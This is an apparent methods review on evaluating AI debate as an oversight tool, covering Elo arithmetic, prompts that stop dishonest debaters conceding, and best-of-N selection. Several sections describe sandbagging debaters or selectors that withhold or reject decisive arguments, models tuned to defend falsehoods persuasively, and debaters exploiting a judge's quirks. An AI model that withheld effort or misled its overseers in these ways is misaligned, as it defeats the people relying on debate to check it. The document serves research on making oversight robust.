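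Unequal strength does surprisingly little harm under this rule. Let A be the truth's advantage in Elo points and G the gap between the models. The stronger model wins with the truth at odds of 10^((A + G)/400) to 1, and the weaker one does so at odds of 10^((A − G)/400) to 1. If the two verdicts are independent, then among questions where the same answer wins twice, the odds that it is the correct one are

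10^((A + G)/400) × 10^((A − G)/400) = 10^(2A/400),

and G has dropped out. With A at 100, the repeated answer is correct 76% of the time, however unequal the models are. What the gap reduces is the number of questions that get an answer at all. Equal models agree on a winner for 54% of questions, and models 200 points apart for only 40%.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. A judge with a firm opinion will choose the same answer twice whatever the debaters write, as the judge in the moral dilemmas often did. It would be sensible to ask the judge for its answer before the debate, and to give less weight to two matching choices if they also match that answer.

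The formula also assumes that a weaker debater argues the same way as a stronger one, only less well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests that a losing player may instead complicate the debate to make the outcome more random, as human players do in Go. Evaluators can reduce the gap in skill by pairing models with similar ratings, or by letting the weaker model choose from more samples.

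Different models also know different things. Michael and colleagues caution that they have not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know, and a debate between two copies of one model can't extract anything that model doesn't know. If the model has never learned why a certain chemical process fails, neither copy will mention the failure, but a different model might.

Ranking models requires debates between different models, so the judge's stylistic preferences no longer cancel out. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* tested the effect of the judge by running a tournament among four debaters seven times, each time with a different judge. Six judges produced the same ranking. The seventh and weakest, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart. These results are reassuring about the choice of judge, but the debaters ranged from Mistral Large down to Mistral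 7B, and judges might well disagree about models that are closer in ability.

### Letting the debaters choose

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. Evaluators usually assign the sides instead, because this guarantees a disagreement and lets them test the judge on falsehoods.

Kenton's team tried a compromise called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the other has to oppose it. The protagonist chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. The team compared this with open consultancy, in which the model also defends its own choice but has no opponent.

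Judges were somewhat less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when the chosen answer was correct, because the opponent talked them out of some right answers, but they were much more accurate when it was wrong. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. Judges in open debate were still more accurate when the protagonist was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was smaller.

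Overall accuracy can hide this benefit, because a judge who trusts the model can also score well on it. Suppose a model chooses correctly 88% of the time. With invented figures, suppose also that a judge in consultancy is 95% accurate when the model is right and 10% accurate when it is wrong, while a judge in debate is 85% and 50% accurate. Consultancy then has the higher overall accuracy, 85% against 81%, though the judge in debate catches five times as many of the model's mistakes. In the actual experiment, open consultancy did have higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text questions. Evaluators who let a model choose its answer should therefore report judge accuracy separately for right and wrong choices.

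Open debate doesn't show whether a model argues better for an answer that it has chosen. For their open debate results, Kenton and colleagues reused the debates with assigned sides and labelled as protagonist whichever debater had been given the model's preferred answer, so neither debater knew that an answer had been chosen. The opponent was a copy of the same model, so it always argued against its own belief. When the protagonist was wrong, the correct answer was therefore defended by a debater that didn't believe it. The lower accuracy in those cases may be due partly to this handicap and partly to harder questions, which a model is more likely to get wrong.

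An evaluator who does let the model choose its side should ask for its answer in a separate conversation, because a side chosen to win is poor evidence of what the model thinks. In the study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues also let models pick a side after describing a judge whose views conflicted with the model's belief. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs without the description.

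Elasky and colleagues give the second debater more freedom. A proposer writes its own solution, and a critic decides before any speeches whether to agree with it. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both can be right or both wrong. This avoids one source of weak argument, but it lets a sandbagging critic hide a flaw it has found by agreeing with the solution. Its output is then the same as that of a critic that looked carefully and found nothing. A critic that must attack at least has to write an objection that somebody can inspect.

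The prompt largely determines how such a critic behaves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested two prompts, one telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and the other telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. With either prompt, the critic's reward rose whenever the judge rejected the solution, so training could push even a mild critic to attack. In an evaluation, a critic with the mild prompt is under no such pressure.

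If both debaters choose their sides freely, both may defend wrong answers. Elasky and Nakasako found that when both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and that reading the debate made this worse. When one of the two answers is known to be correct, assigning sides ensures that one debater defends it. For open-ended work, the judge needs to be able to reject both sides.

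### Which arrangement to use

A test of whether debate helps a judge on questions with known answers should use copies of one model, with assigned sides and a randomised order. The model should also answer each question before the debate, so that judge accuracy can be reported separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. The second group shows how well the judge does when the honest side argues for an answer the model did not give.

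When debate is used to find an answer that nobody knows, the debaters should be two models of similar strength, preferably from different developers. They should debate twice, swapping answers the second time, and the judge should read each transcript in both orders. An answer should be accepted only if it wins every time. Otherwise the question should count as undecided, even if one model won both debates.

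To produce a ranking, every model must debate the others, or at least a well-spread selection of them, and argue both answers. Using judges from several model families makes it easier to see whether a model is winning on style. Each model should get separate ratings for the honest and dishonest roles.

To find out how dangerous a model's persuasion could be, evaluators should have it argue the dishonest side against a strong model of a different kind, and use the same opponent throughout. If the opponent were a copy of the tested model, each improvement to the prompt or the training would make both the liar and its critic better, so the win rate might not change. A fixed opponent makes any improvement visible, but it can't make a sandbagging model try harder.

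When a critic reviews a piece of work, such as a program or a research plan, it should first record privately whether it thinks the work is sound. It must then write the strongest objection it can, whatever it answered, and the judge should see both the answer and the objection.

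## Writing the prompts and preventing concessions

The evaluator assigns one debater a false answer to defend, usually one that the model itself would reject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that look correct, so the model gets little practice at making a falsehood sound plausible. Khan and colleagues call the result a self-defeating bias. Their debaters often conceded even when the prompt told them not to.

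### Which falsehoods models give up on

Khan's team had the most trouble with question sets such as MMLU (exam questions from many school and university subjects) and AQuA (algebra word problems). To defend a wrong answer to an algebra problem, a debater has to include a false step in its working. The models often gave up, or wrote the faulty solution and then pointed out the error they had introduced. Rewriting the prompts did not fix this.

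Debaters rarely conceded on the long science-fiction stories. In a text that long, a debater can usually find real lines that seem to support the most tempting wrong answer, so it can mislead the judge by quoting selectively, without inventing anything.

That evidence comes from models of 2023 and early 2024. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) counted concessions by newer models that were trying to persuade people, with no opposing debater. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they were told to argue for the false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they were told to argue for the true one.

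Almost half of these concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9), and it conceded 54% of the time. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions at all. Some false answers are evidently very hard for anyone to defend coherently. Human participants also played the persuader in one experiment and conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, so honesty training can't be the whole explanation.

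Models with the false answer conceded more often when the participant disagreed with them at the start (11.0%) than when the participant agreed (2.6%). A debater faces an opponent who objects in every round, so concessions may be more common in debates than in these conversations.

The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. In the fourth, GPT-5 did not concede in any of 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions with the most concessions by then, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of its false-answer conversations on the remaining questions. Given the design, GPT-5 probably argued for the false answer in about 220 conversations. At GPT-4.5's rate, it would have conceded in about ten of them. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations where it argued for a falsehood, up from 66% for GPT-4.5. A commercial model with ordinary training can therefore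 defend false answers without conceding, at least on questions like these.

Other recent models concede more readily. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, so some of those concessions followed the researchers' instructions. All of these models now have successors, and the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that evaluators should measure the concession rate separately for each model.

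### Setting up the debate

The simplest way to reduce concessions is to choose questions that have a defensible wrong answer. Khan's team gave the dishonest side the most tempting wrong answer and dropped any question that at least half of the annotators got right after 45 seconds with the story. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong option, which is likely to be easier to dismiss. But for school mathematics, they had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and gave the dishonest side a wrong result from one of them. A mistake that a model really made should be easier to defend than an arbitrary number.

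Selecting questions makes concessions rarer but doesn't make the model better at defending a falsehood. It also doesn't help an evaluator who needs the answer to one particular question.

The debater also needs a private space to reason, hidden from both the judge and the opponent. Khan and colleagues ran tournaments between four versions of their prompt and found that this space made both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo much more persuasive. The instructions for using it changed each round, telling debaters first to give the judge some context, then to attack the opponent's argument, and then to answer the opponent's criticisms. Without such advice, debaters often repeated themselves or kept building their own case. The team also inserted a pre-written reply into the conversation in which the model appeared to confirm which answer it would defend. This noticeably reduced Claude 2.1's concessions.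 Telling debaters how the judge would score them helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all.

Checking quotations limits how much a dishonest debater can make up, but it also lets a model that tends to avoid lying build a misleading case out of genuine passages. When Khan's team removed quotations and left only arguments, judge accuracy fell because the dishonest side could lie more freely. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both. Checking works only if the judge takes the results into account. With the team's early judge prompts, changing "verified" labels to "unverified" did not affect the verdicts, and only more explicit instructions fixed this.

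Word limits have to be in place before anyone tunes the prompts, because model judges favour longer arguments. In another of Khan's tournaments, debaters that aimed for 200 or 300 words got higher ratings than those that aimed for 100, so a prompt could appear to improve persuasion just by producing more text. The team asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. It generated three candidates for every argument it needed, and shortened overlong ones when too few fell within the limits.

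A length limit also has drawbacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a limit of 150 words or less was needed to stop the critic from winning through sheer length, but that it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. This probably hurts the honest side more, because refuting a false claim often takes more words than making it. Human judges may not need such tight limits, since 56% of those who answered a survey by Khan's team said longer arguments were easier to judge.

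### Tuning on win rate

Once the format is settled, the evaluator can try different prompts and keep the best. Choosing prompts by judge accuracy can select the wrong one, because accuracy also rises when the dishonest debater argues weakly.

In the earlier example, defending the truth is worth 100 Elo points and the judge is right 64% of the time. Suppose one new prompt makes the debater 50 points stronger in both roles, while another makes it 50 points weaker only on the dishonest side. When two copies of the debater use the same prompt, the first prompt leaves the judge's accuracy at 64% and the second raises it to 70%. An evaluator who chooses prompts by accuracy will pick the second. But if each new prompt debates the original one, arguing both answers to every question, the first wins 57% of its debates and the second only 47%.

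Khan's team tuned its debater prompts using Elo ratings from debates in which the debaters argued both sides. The team also recommends that researchers judge some debates themselves, without knowing the answers, to see how convincing the dishonest side is. By doing this, the team quickly noticed that debaters were conceding, repeating quotations and ignoring their opponents.

Small changes in wording can unexpectedly increase concessions. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, the consultant conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. They had similar trouble with critique-and-refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it, because the critic could demand improvements that were impossible for a false answer. It helped to repeat the assigned answer, to let the debater ignore criticism that would damage its case, and to tell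 the critic to help the debater keep arguing for its side. Some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models, so the team eventually tuned the prompts on both at once.

A single word in the prompt can affect what evidence debaters find. Kenton and colleagues found that debaters asked for a "quote" tended to look for lines spoken by characters, so they found nothing in articles without such lines. Asking for a "passage" instead solved the problem.

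If debaters concede in an extra 3% of debates, the effect is hard to see in the accuracy figure. In a set of 400 debates, that is 12 more concessions, and if the judge would have been right in 60% of those debates anyway, accuracy rises by only about one percentage point. Counting concessions directly is a better way to detect the increase.

### The same prompt for both sides, or different ones

Khan and colleagues advise giving both debaters the same prompt, apart from the assigned answer, for four reasons. A model that learns from its prompt that its answer is wrong, or that it should deceive, is more likely to concede. Different prompts may also make the two sides write differently, which could hint to the judge which answer is correct. If the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, copies of a model should debate under identical instructions. Finally, when nobody knows the correct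 answer, there is no way to decide which debater should get the dishonest prompt.

The team tried giving the dishonest debater tips on how to deceive, but judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending a wrong answer. Similarly, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a newer model was instructed to give a wrong final answer and, before training had much effect, sometimes revealed this to the judge with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

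There is still a good case for separate prompts when the evaluator has an answer key and wants to know how badly a judge could be misled. The evaluator knows which side is dishonest and isn't training any model, so the only remaining risks are that a debater will concede or tip off the judge, and both can be measured. A neutral prompt shared by both sides tests the judge only against deception that a model comes up with without being told to deceive. A model trained to win, or set up to deceive, might be much better at misleading the judge.

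When each debater gets its own prompt, the honest side's prompt needs care too. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) set a "Confident Falsehood Defender", whose prompt forbade any expression of doubt, against a neutral explainer that was given the correct answer and told not to use persuasive techniques. This tests whether a judge prefers a plainly stated truth to a forceful lie. It can't show how well debate protects the judge, because the honest side isn't allowed to argue at full strength.

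For a worst-case test, the evaluator should tune the dishonest side's prompt on its win rate against a fixed opponent that uses its own strongest prompt. To check whether the deceptive prompt produces a style that the judge recognizes as dishonest, the evaluator can also give the same prompt to a debater arguing for the correct answer. If the judge then rejects many more correct answers than before, it is probably reacting to the style.

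An evaluator can also give both sides permission to mislead. Khan's team told consultants that winning was the primary objective, "not absolute honesty", and told debaters the same in debates where the judge could ask questions. The prompt for ordinary debates had no such line. Human judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, so the permission may have made little difference, although the judges' questions could have offset it. Consultants always had this permission, so the prompts weren't quite equal in the published comparison between ordinary debate and consultancy.

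### Examples and helpful-only models

Adding examples of good debates to the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, did little for Khan's debaters. The team gave Claude 2.1 transcripts with the winner clearly marked, balanced between wins for the correct and the incorrect answer. Eight examples raised its rating slightly, while 32 lowered it below the rating with no examples. Choosing the best of eight sampled arguments worked far better than either. The examples left out the stories, so they showed which lines a winner had quoted but not which ones it had passed over, which may be why they helped so little. This was one test of one old model, and newer models may make better use of long prompts.

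A more drastic option is to use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but doesn't get the further training in honesty and refusal. Khan and colleagues believed such models would do better on the mathematics and general-knowledge questions where their own models kept conceding. Kenton and colleagues also thought it would be interesting to repeat their study with helpful-only models. Neither team tested this. GPT-5's record in the persuasion study suggests that removing the honesty training isn't always necessary. Human debaters conceded too, which suggests that removing it wouldn't always prevent concessions.

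A fair test would run both versions of a model on the same questions and rate them separately in each role. If honesty training is the obstacle, the helpful-only version should score higher mainly when arguing the dishonest side. The helpful-only version's results would be useful for judging the debate protocol or estimating how dangerous a model could be if someone removed its safeguards, but less informative about the version the public uses. Outside evaluators would usually need the developer's cooperation, and those who can't get it may have to rely on fine-tuning.

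### Counting concessions

Jones and colleagues had two researchers label a sample of conversations by hand, then used GPT-5.5 to label every conversation. The model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. While checking the labels, the team noticed that some persuaders had never argued for their assigned answer. These cases didn't count as concessions, because the persuaders had no position to abandon. Using a second label, the team found such failures in 3.5% of the models' conversations, only 30% of which had already been labeled as concessions. Together, the two labels cover about 6.5% of the models' conversations, compared with 4.0% for concessions alone.

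An evaluator should label both open concessions and failures to argue, without showing the labeller which answer is correct. The evaluator should count these separately for each side and each question, because a single question can account for half the total. The count should include the honest side, because a model that is mistaken about the question may concede the correct answer it was assigned to defend.

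Suppose the judge is right in 300 of 400 debates, and the dishonest side concedes in 30 of those 300. Accuracy is 75% if the conceded debates are counted and 73% (270 out of 370) if they are excluded. If the dishonest side had argued properly in those 30 debates and won them all, accuracy would have been 68%. So accuracy across 400 fully argued debates would be between 68% and 75%, assuming the results of the other 370 stayed the same.

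Excluding conversations where the model conceded may understate the truth's advantage. In a sample of 677 conversations where the participant initially disagreed with the model, Jones and colleagues found that models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Removing 12 concessions pushed this difference slightly below statistical significance. But a model may concede because the other person understands the question so well that persuasion looks hopeless, and that person would probably have ended up with the true answer anyway. The researchers therefore treat the remaining advantage as a lower bound.

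The same problem affects comparisons between protocols. If a model concedes on a question in consultancy but not in debate, removing only the consultancy run leaves debate with an extra question whose false answer is hard to defend, which makes debate look better. The evaluator should remove that question from both protocols.

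## Choosing the best of several sampled arguments

A language model that answers the same prompt sixteen times will write sixteen different arguments of varying quality. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N drafts, another model (the selector) rates them, and only the top draft enters the debate. The method requires no access to the model's weights, and Khan's team used it to get the 88% and 76% accuracies in the hidden-story experiment. It makes debaters more persuasive, but it can only select arguments they already had a reasonable chance of writing.

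### How the selection works

Khan and colleagues repeated the same steps for each debater in every round:

1. The debater writes N responses to one prompt. For N from 2 to 16 the team set the temperature, which controls how varied the model's wording is, to 0.8 instead of the 0.4 it used for single drafts.
2. A program removes the debater's private reasoning and checks the quotations against the story.
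3. The program adds each draft to its own copy of the transcript. Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument doesn't exist yet, and a placeholder fills the gap: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The selector, which can't read the story, gets nearly the same instructions as the judge and must reply with A or B. The draft's score is the log probability of the letter that stands for the debater's answer. If that letter isn't among the five likeliest replies, the draft scores −100, which in practice rejects it.
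5. The draft with the highest score goes into the real transcript, and the program discards the others.

With N at 16, the selector rates 96 drafts for a debate of six arguments. The debaters write about 288, because the team generated three responses for every draft it needed to meet the word limits.

The placeholder makes the selector's task unrealistically easy. In one published example, two drafts for the same answer scored −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Either draft would almost certainly beat an opponent who offers no argument. The ranking therefore depends on small differences near the top of the scale, and is weak evidence of which draft would hold up best against a real reply. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was also unreliable. In a quarter of the cases the team examined, it was more than 98% confident even though it reversed its verdict when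 the answers swapped places.

### Revising instead of resampling

Critique-and-refinement uses some model calls for revision. After the selector picks the best draft, a critic that can read the story writes several critiques of that draft. A selector picks the most helpful critique, the debater rewrites its argument several times in response, and the judge-like selector chooses among the rewrites. With N drafts, N rewrites and C critiques, this takes 2N + C calls, so using four drafts, four rewrites and eight critiques takes as many calls as best-of-16.

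For GPT-4-Turbo, plain sampling was clearly the better use of sixteen calls. Across three judges, GPT-4-Turbo ranked first of 20 debaters with best-of-16, fourth with best-of-4, and fifth with the combined method. Claude 2.1 ranked one place higher with the combined method than with best-of-16. Critiques without extra drafts helped GPT-4-Turbo very little, as a version with sixteen critiques won 50.4% of its debates against a version with none.

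Khan and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to write useful critiques than to recognise good arguments. When given five suggestions, their debaters tried to include all of them and ignored the word limit, so the team cut the number to two. The dishonest side was more likely to mention the critique in front of the judge, and the team had to reject drafts containing the word "critique". Current models may well revise better than those of 2023, so evaluators should rerun this comparison before they rule out revision.

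### What sixteen samples bought

The 20 debaters in Khan's tournament were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 with different numbers of drafts and critiques. Each match paired debaters of similar standing on 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo was the selector and the main judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts.

In some matches, the same model played both sides with different numbers of drafts, which isolates the effect of N. The last row compares two models without selection.

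| First debater against second | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 drafts against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts against 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
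| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 1 draft, against Claude 2.1, 1 draft | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% |

Extra drafts helped weaker models most, but the choice of debater mattered more than the number of drafts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, writing sixteen drafts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating by about 214 Elo points, yet its overall rating was still 60 points below that of Claude 2.1 writing a single draft.

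The researchers report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond 16 drafts, and suggest that the higher temperature they used for 32 may have made the drafts too varied. But in direct matches, GPT-4-Turbo also gained almost nothing between 8 and 16 drafts, where the temperature was the same. Perhaps the selector was already scoring the best drafts so close to certainty that it couldn't rank them reliably. A plateau like this may be due to the selector rather than the debater, so it isn't good evidence that the debater has reached full strength.

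Judge accuracy rose with the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, accuracy correlated strongly with the tournament ratings, and the trend held for all three judges. Much of the trend comes from differences between models, though, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when one model writes more drafts.

In consultancy, where nobody argues back, judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Picking the best of several arguments improved dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that sampling gave their models, which were trained to be honest, a chance to find deceptive approaches they rarely used.

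The honest side gained more from best-of-N in actual debates, although the debaters' drafts suggested that the dishonest side had more to gain. When GPT-4-Turbo rated sixteen drafts, the gap between the best and the worst was wider for the dishonest side. One likely reason for the honest side's larger gain is that a better honest argument also exposes the opponent's weak points, which has no value in consultancy. The quotation check probably helped too, because the selector was instructed to distrust unverified quotes and debaters with best-of-N used more verified ones. Making an argument more persuasive in this task therefore often meant adding real evidence.

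### When the selector and the judge differ

Khan's team used GPT-4-Turbo as both selector and judge. When the team switched the selector to GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, the judge became less accurate and its accuracy rose less clearly with debater strength. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences. GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards the first answer, so it may have been a poor selector. The comparison assumed that the debaters' ratings stayed the same under the new selector, which is unlikely.

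In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 by similar margins with all three judges when neither debater used a selector. But the gains from selection were smaller when the judge wasn't GPT-4-Turbo, the model used as the selector. In Elo points, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain from sixteen drafts was about four-fifths as large with Claude 2.1 judging as with GPT-4-Turbo judging, and about half as large with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging. Claude 2.1's gain from four drafts shrank similarly. Some of what the selector rewarded seems to have worked only on GPT-4-Turbo, though much of it worked on other models too.

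The selector never matches a human judge exactly. Khan's experiments with people and GPT-4 models used between one and sixteen drafts, and debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%. The prompts, questions and sometimes the model also changed, so this doesn't show that the number of drafts is irrelevant. But the evidence linking the number of drafts to accuracy comes mainly from model judges.

### Why best-of-4 did not help Kenton's judges

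Kenton and colleagues found no such link. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts, and the same model then compared them and picked the most persuasive. Its rating rose, but judge accuracy was not significantly higher than with single drafts. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is supposed to imitate what training would do. (Their rating formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so 100 of their points equal 80 of Khan's.)

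Having just four drafts to choose from can only be part of the explanation. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of sixteen about 1.8. Best-of-4 should therefore bring more than half the benefit of best-of-16. In Khan's tournament, best-of-4 lifted Claude 2.1 by 79 points.

It also isn't clear that the debater was bad at choosing among its own drafts. GPT-4-Turbo both wrote and rated the arguments for Khan's strongest debaters too. Comparing drafts directly also avoids the problem with the placeholder, which is one reason Kenton's team preferred it. Gemini may have picked arguments that suited Gemini better than they suited the weaker judges, but its rating rose when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The selection evidently made the debater more persuasive without helping the honest side much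 more than the dishonest one.

The choice of tasks explains more, because on most of them the judge had the same information as the debaters, and better arguments may not have addressed what was going wrong. Kenton's team read 24 debates from tasks without hidden text, all of which its strongest judge had gotten wrong. On logic puzzles, the judge's reasoning errors caused 11 of 12 mistakes. The honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw, and choosing the best of sixteen drafts can't do much when the judge ignores a correct objection. On questions about common misconceptions, half of the 12 mistakes came from ambiguous questions. Weak arguments from the honest side explain only three of the 24 cases, whereas poor quotations contributed to two-thirds of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan's experiment.

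Newer models can have a similar problem. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from a critic, the judges mostly summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. Choosing the most persuasive of several speeches does little to make judges check claims. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so improving them probably wouldn't have helped either.

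This explanation fits the hidden-text tasks less well, one of which used Khan's questions. Kenton and colleagues mention no improvement on these tasks either. Another of these tasks, BoolQ, asks about Wikipedia articles, and a judge may know the answers without reading them. Engels and colleagues found that ratings on BoolQ mostly stayed flat for both judges and debaters as models became more capable.

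Kenton's experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect. Suppose best-of-4 raises a debater's rating by 79 points, and a quarter of that gain (an invented share) adds to the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. Accuracy would then rise from 76% to about 78%. The three hidden-text tasks had 128 questions each, or 384 in total, so the margin of error on the difference between two accuracies is roughly six percentage points. The null result is therefore compatible with a small benefit on hidden-text questions. An experiment that varied N and the selector on the same questions could distinguish between these explanations.

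Later studies have mostly varied factors other than N, so how N affects accuracy in current models is still largely untested. Reedi and colleagues came closest, using open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on hidden-story questions. They compared their evolutionary method with a version of best-of-N that samples debating instructions instead of arguments. In that version, one model wrote as many instructions as the evolutionary method would have produced (385 in a typical run), without learning from earlier results. The evolved instructions earned higher ratings, which suggests that building on each round's winners finds stronger strategies than sampling alone.

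### What sampling cannot find

Let p be the probability that a single draft contains the argument that would settle the debate. If drafts are independent, the probability that at least one of N drafts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per draft | Chance with 16 drafts | Drafts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |

Best-of-16 is therefore very useful for arguments that a model finds now and then, and nearly useless for those it almost never writes.

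The formula overestimates the chance of getting the decisive argument when p varies between questions. Suppose the argument appears in half of the drafts on one question in ten, and never on the others. The average chance per draft is still 5%, but a set of sixteen drafts will contain the argument on only 10% of questions, not the 56% the formula gives, and a thousand drafts would do no better. p can vary like this because a model that misreads a passage tends to misread it every time. This could be another reason why ratings level off.

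In the hidden-story debates that human judges got wrong, the honest side often left out the decisive line, even with sixteen drafts to choose from. Either none of the drafts quoted the line, or the selector rejected the ones that did, perhaps because it had no access to the story and underrated the line. An evaluator can find out which happened by saving the rejected drafts and having someone with access to the story read them. If any of them quote the line, the evaluation needs a better selector; otherwise, more drafts or a different prompt might help.

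Not finding an argument in the drafts is weak evidence that p is low. If none of sixteen drafts contains the argument, p could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. After a thousand such drafts, the limit falls to 0.3%. Even then, the evaluator has measured only how often the model writes the argument under this prompt, not whether it could write it.

That distinction matters most for a sandbagging model. Suppose a model would write the decisive argument in 5% of drafts at full effort, but withholds it in 98% of those cases. Then p falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finding the argument in sixteen drafts drops from 56% to 1.6%. The evaluator would need about 820 drafts to get back to 56%. If the model always withholds the argument, sampling more drafts won't help. Whatever makes the model hold back in one draft will probably do so in the others, as with two copies of a model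 in a debate.

Sampling works against a model that usually, but not always, withholds its strongest argument. If the model includes that argument in only 0.1% of drafts, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in a thousand drafts. The evaluator still needs a selector that can identify the draft containing it and choose that one.

### Selectors that reject the best argument

A sandbagging model can also undermine selection when it acts as the selector. If the decisive argument appears in at least one of sixteen drafts 56% of the time, but the selector keeps it only one time in ten, the judge reads it in 5.6% of debates, hardly more often than with a single draft. If the selector instead picks a draft without the argument whenever there is one, the judge almost never reads it, and best-of-16 is worse than no selection.

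The risk is greatest when the debater's own model rates the drafts, because a tendency to hold back then affects both writing and selection. A selector from another developer is safer, even if it makes the debater slightly less persuasive to the judge. A cheaper precaution is to have a second model rate the saved drafts and to read those on which the two selectors disagree strongly. Withholding the source text from the selector, as Khan's team did, makes it harder for the selector to identify the decisive draft and deliberately reject it, but also makes accidental errors more likely.

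A selector can also be too good at predicting the judge. It picks whatever makes the judge more likely to agree, whether that is a decisive quotation or a confident tone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that a trick that works equally well for true and false answers shouldn't improve accuracy when debaters learn to use it. In that experiment, consultants trained against one judge began to repeat themselves and to use arguments that persuaded this judge but not other models. Debaters trained against opponents didn't do this, though the critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* could learn to exploit its judge.

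Selecting the best of N drafts is milder than training, because it can make any particular argument at most N times as likely to reach the judge. With best-of-16, a trick that appears in one draft in a thousand will appear in at most 1.6% of the arguments the judge sees, but one that appears in one draft in ten can appear in most of them.

In experiments by Reedi and colleagues, instructions selected for winning led to judge accuracy on new questions at least as high as instructions selected for accuracy did. But in one run with a small model, instructions based on rational argument were ahead for most of the 20 generations, until those based on deception overtook them in the last two. Accuracy can therefore look fine at one level of selection and get worse at a higher level.

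For this reason, an evaluator should also have the debates judged by a model that played no part in the selection. If the debaters' advantage over their single-draft versions disappears with the new judge, the selection probably favored arguments that exploited the old judge's quirks. For a worst-case test of a particular judge, the evaluator should instead match the selector to that judge as closely as possible, since an attacker would do the same.

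### Equal samples and equal strength

Evaluators usually give both debaters the same number of drafts (N), but this doesn't ensure that both come equally close to their best. Models tend to argue more persuasively for what they believe, as Carro and colleagues found with moral dilemmas, so a debater defending a falsehood may need more drafts to reach its best argument.

Suppose an evaluator measures each side against a fixed set of opponents and gets these invented ratings:

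| Drafts per argument | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 70% |
| 4 | 230 | 110 | 67% |
| 16 | 240 | 160 | 61% |
| 64 | 240 | 190 | 57% |

The honest side hardly improves after four drafts, while the dishonest side is still improving at sixty-four. An evaluator who stops at sixteen for both will report 61%, instead of the 57% they would get with sixty-four. Stopping early could equally make debate look worse than it is, as it would in Khan's debates, where the honest side gained more from extra effort.

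The aim in choosing N is to bring each side close to its own limit. With an answer key, the evaluator can raise N separately for each side until that side's win rate against fixed opponents stops improving, and plot the judge's accuracy against N to see whether it has levelled off. Adjusting N until both sides have the same rating would be a mistake. The judge would then be right 50% of the time by construction, because the adjustment removes the advantage of arguing for the truth, which the evaluation is meant to measure.

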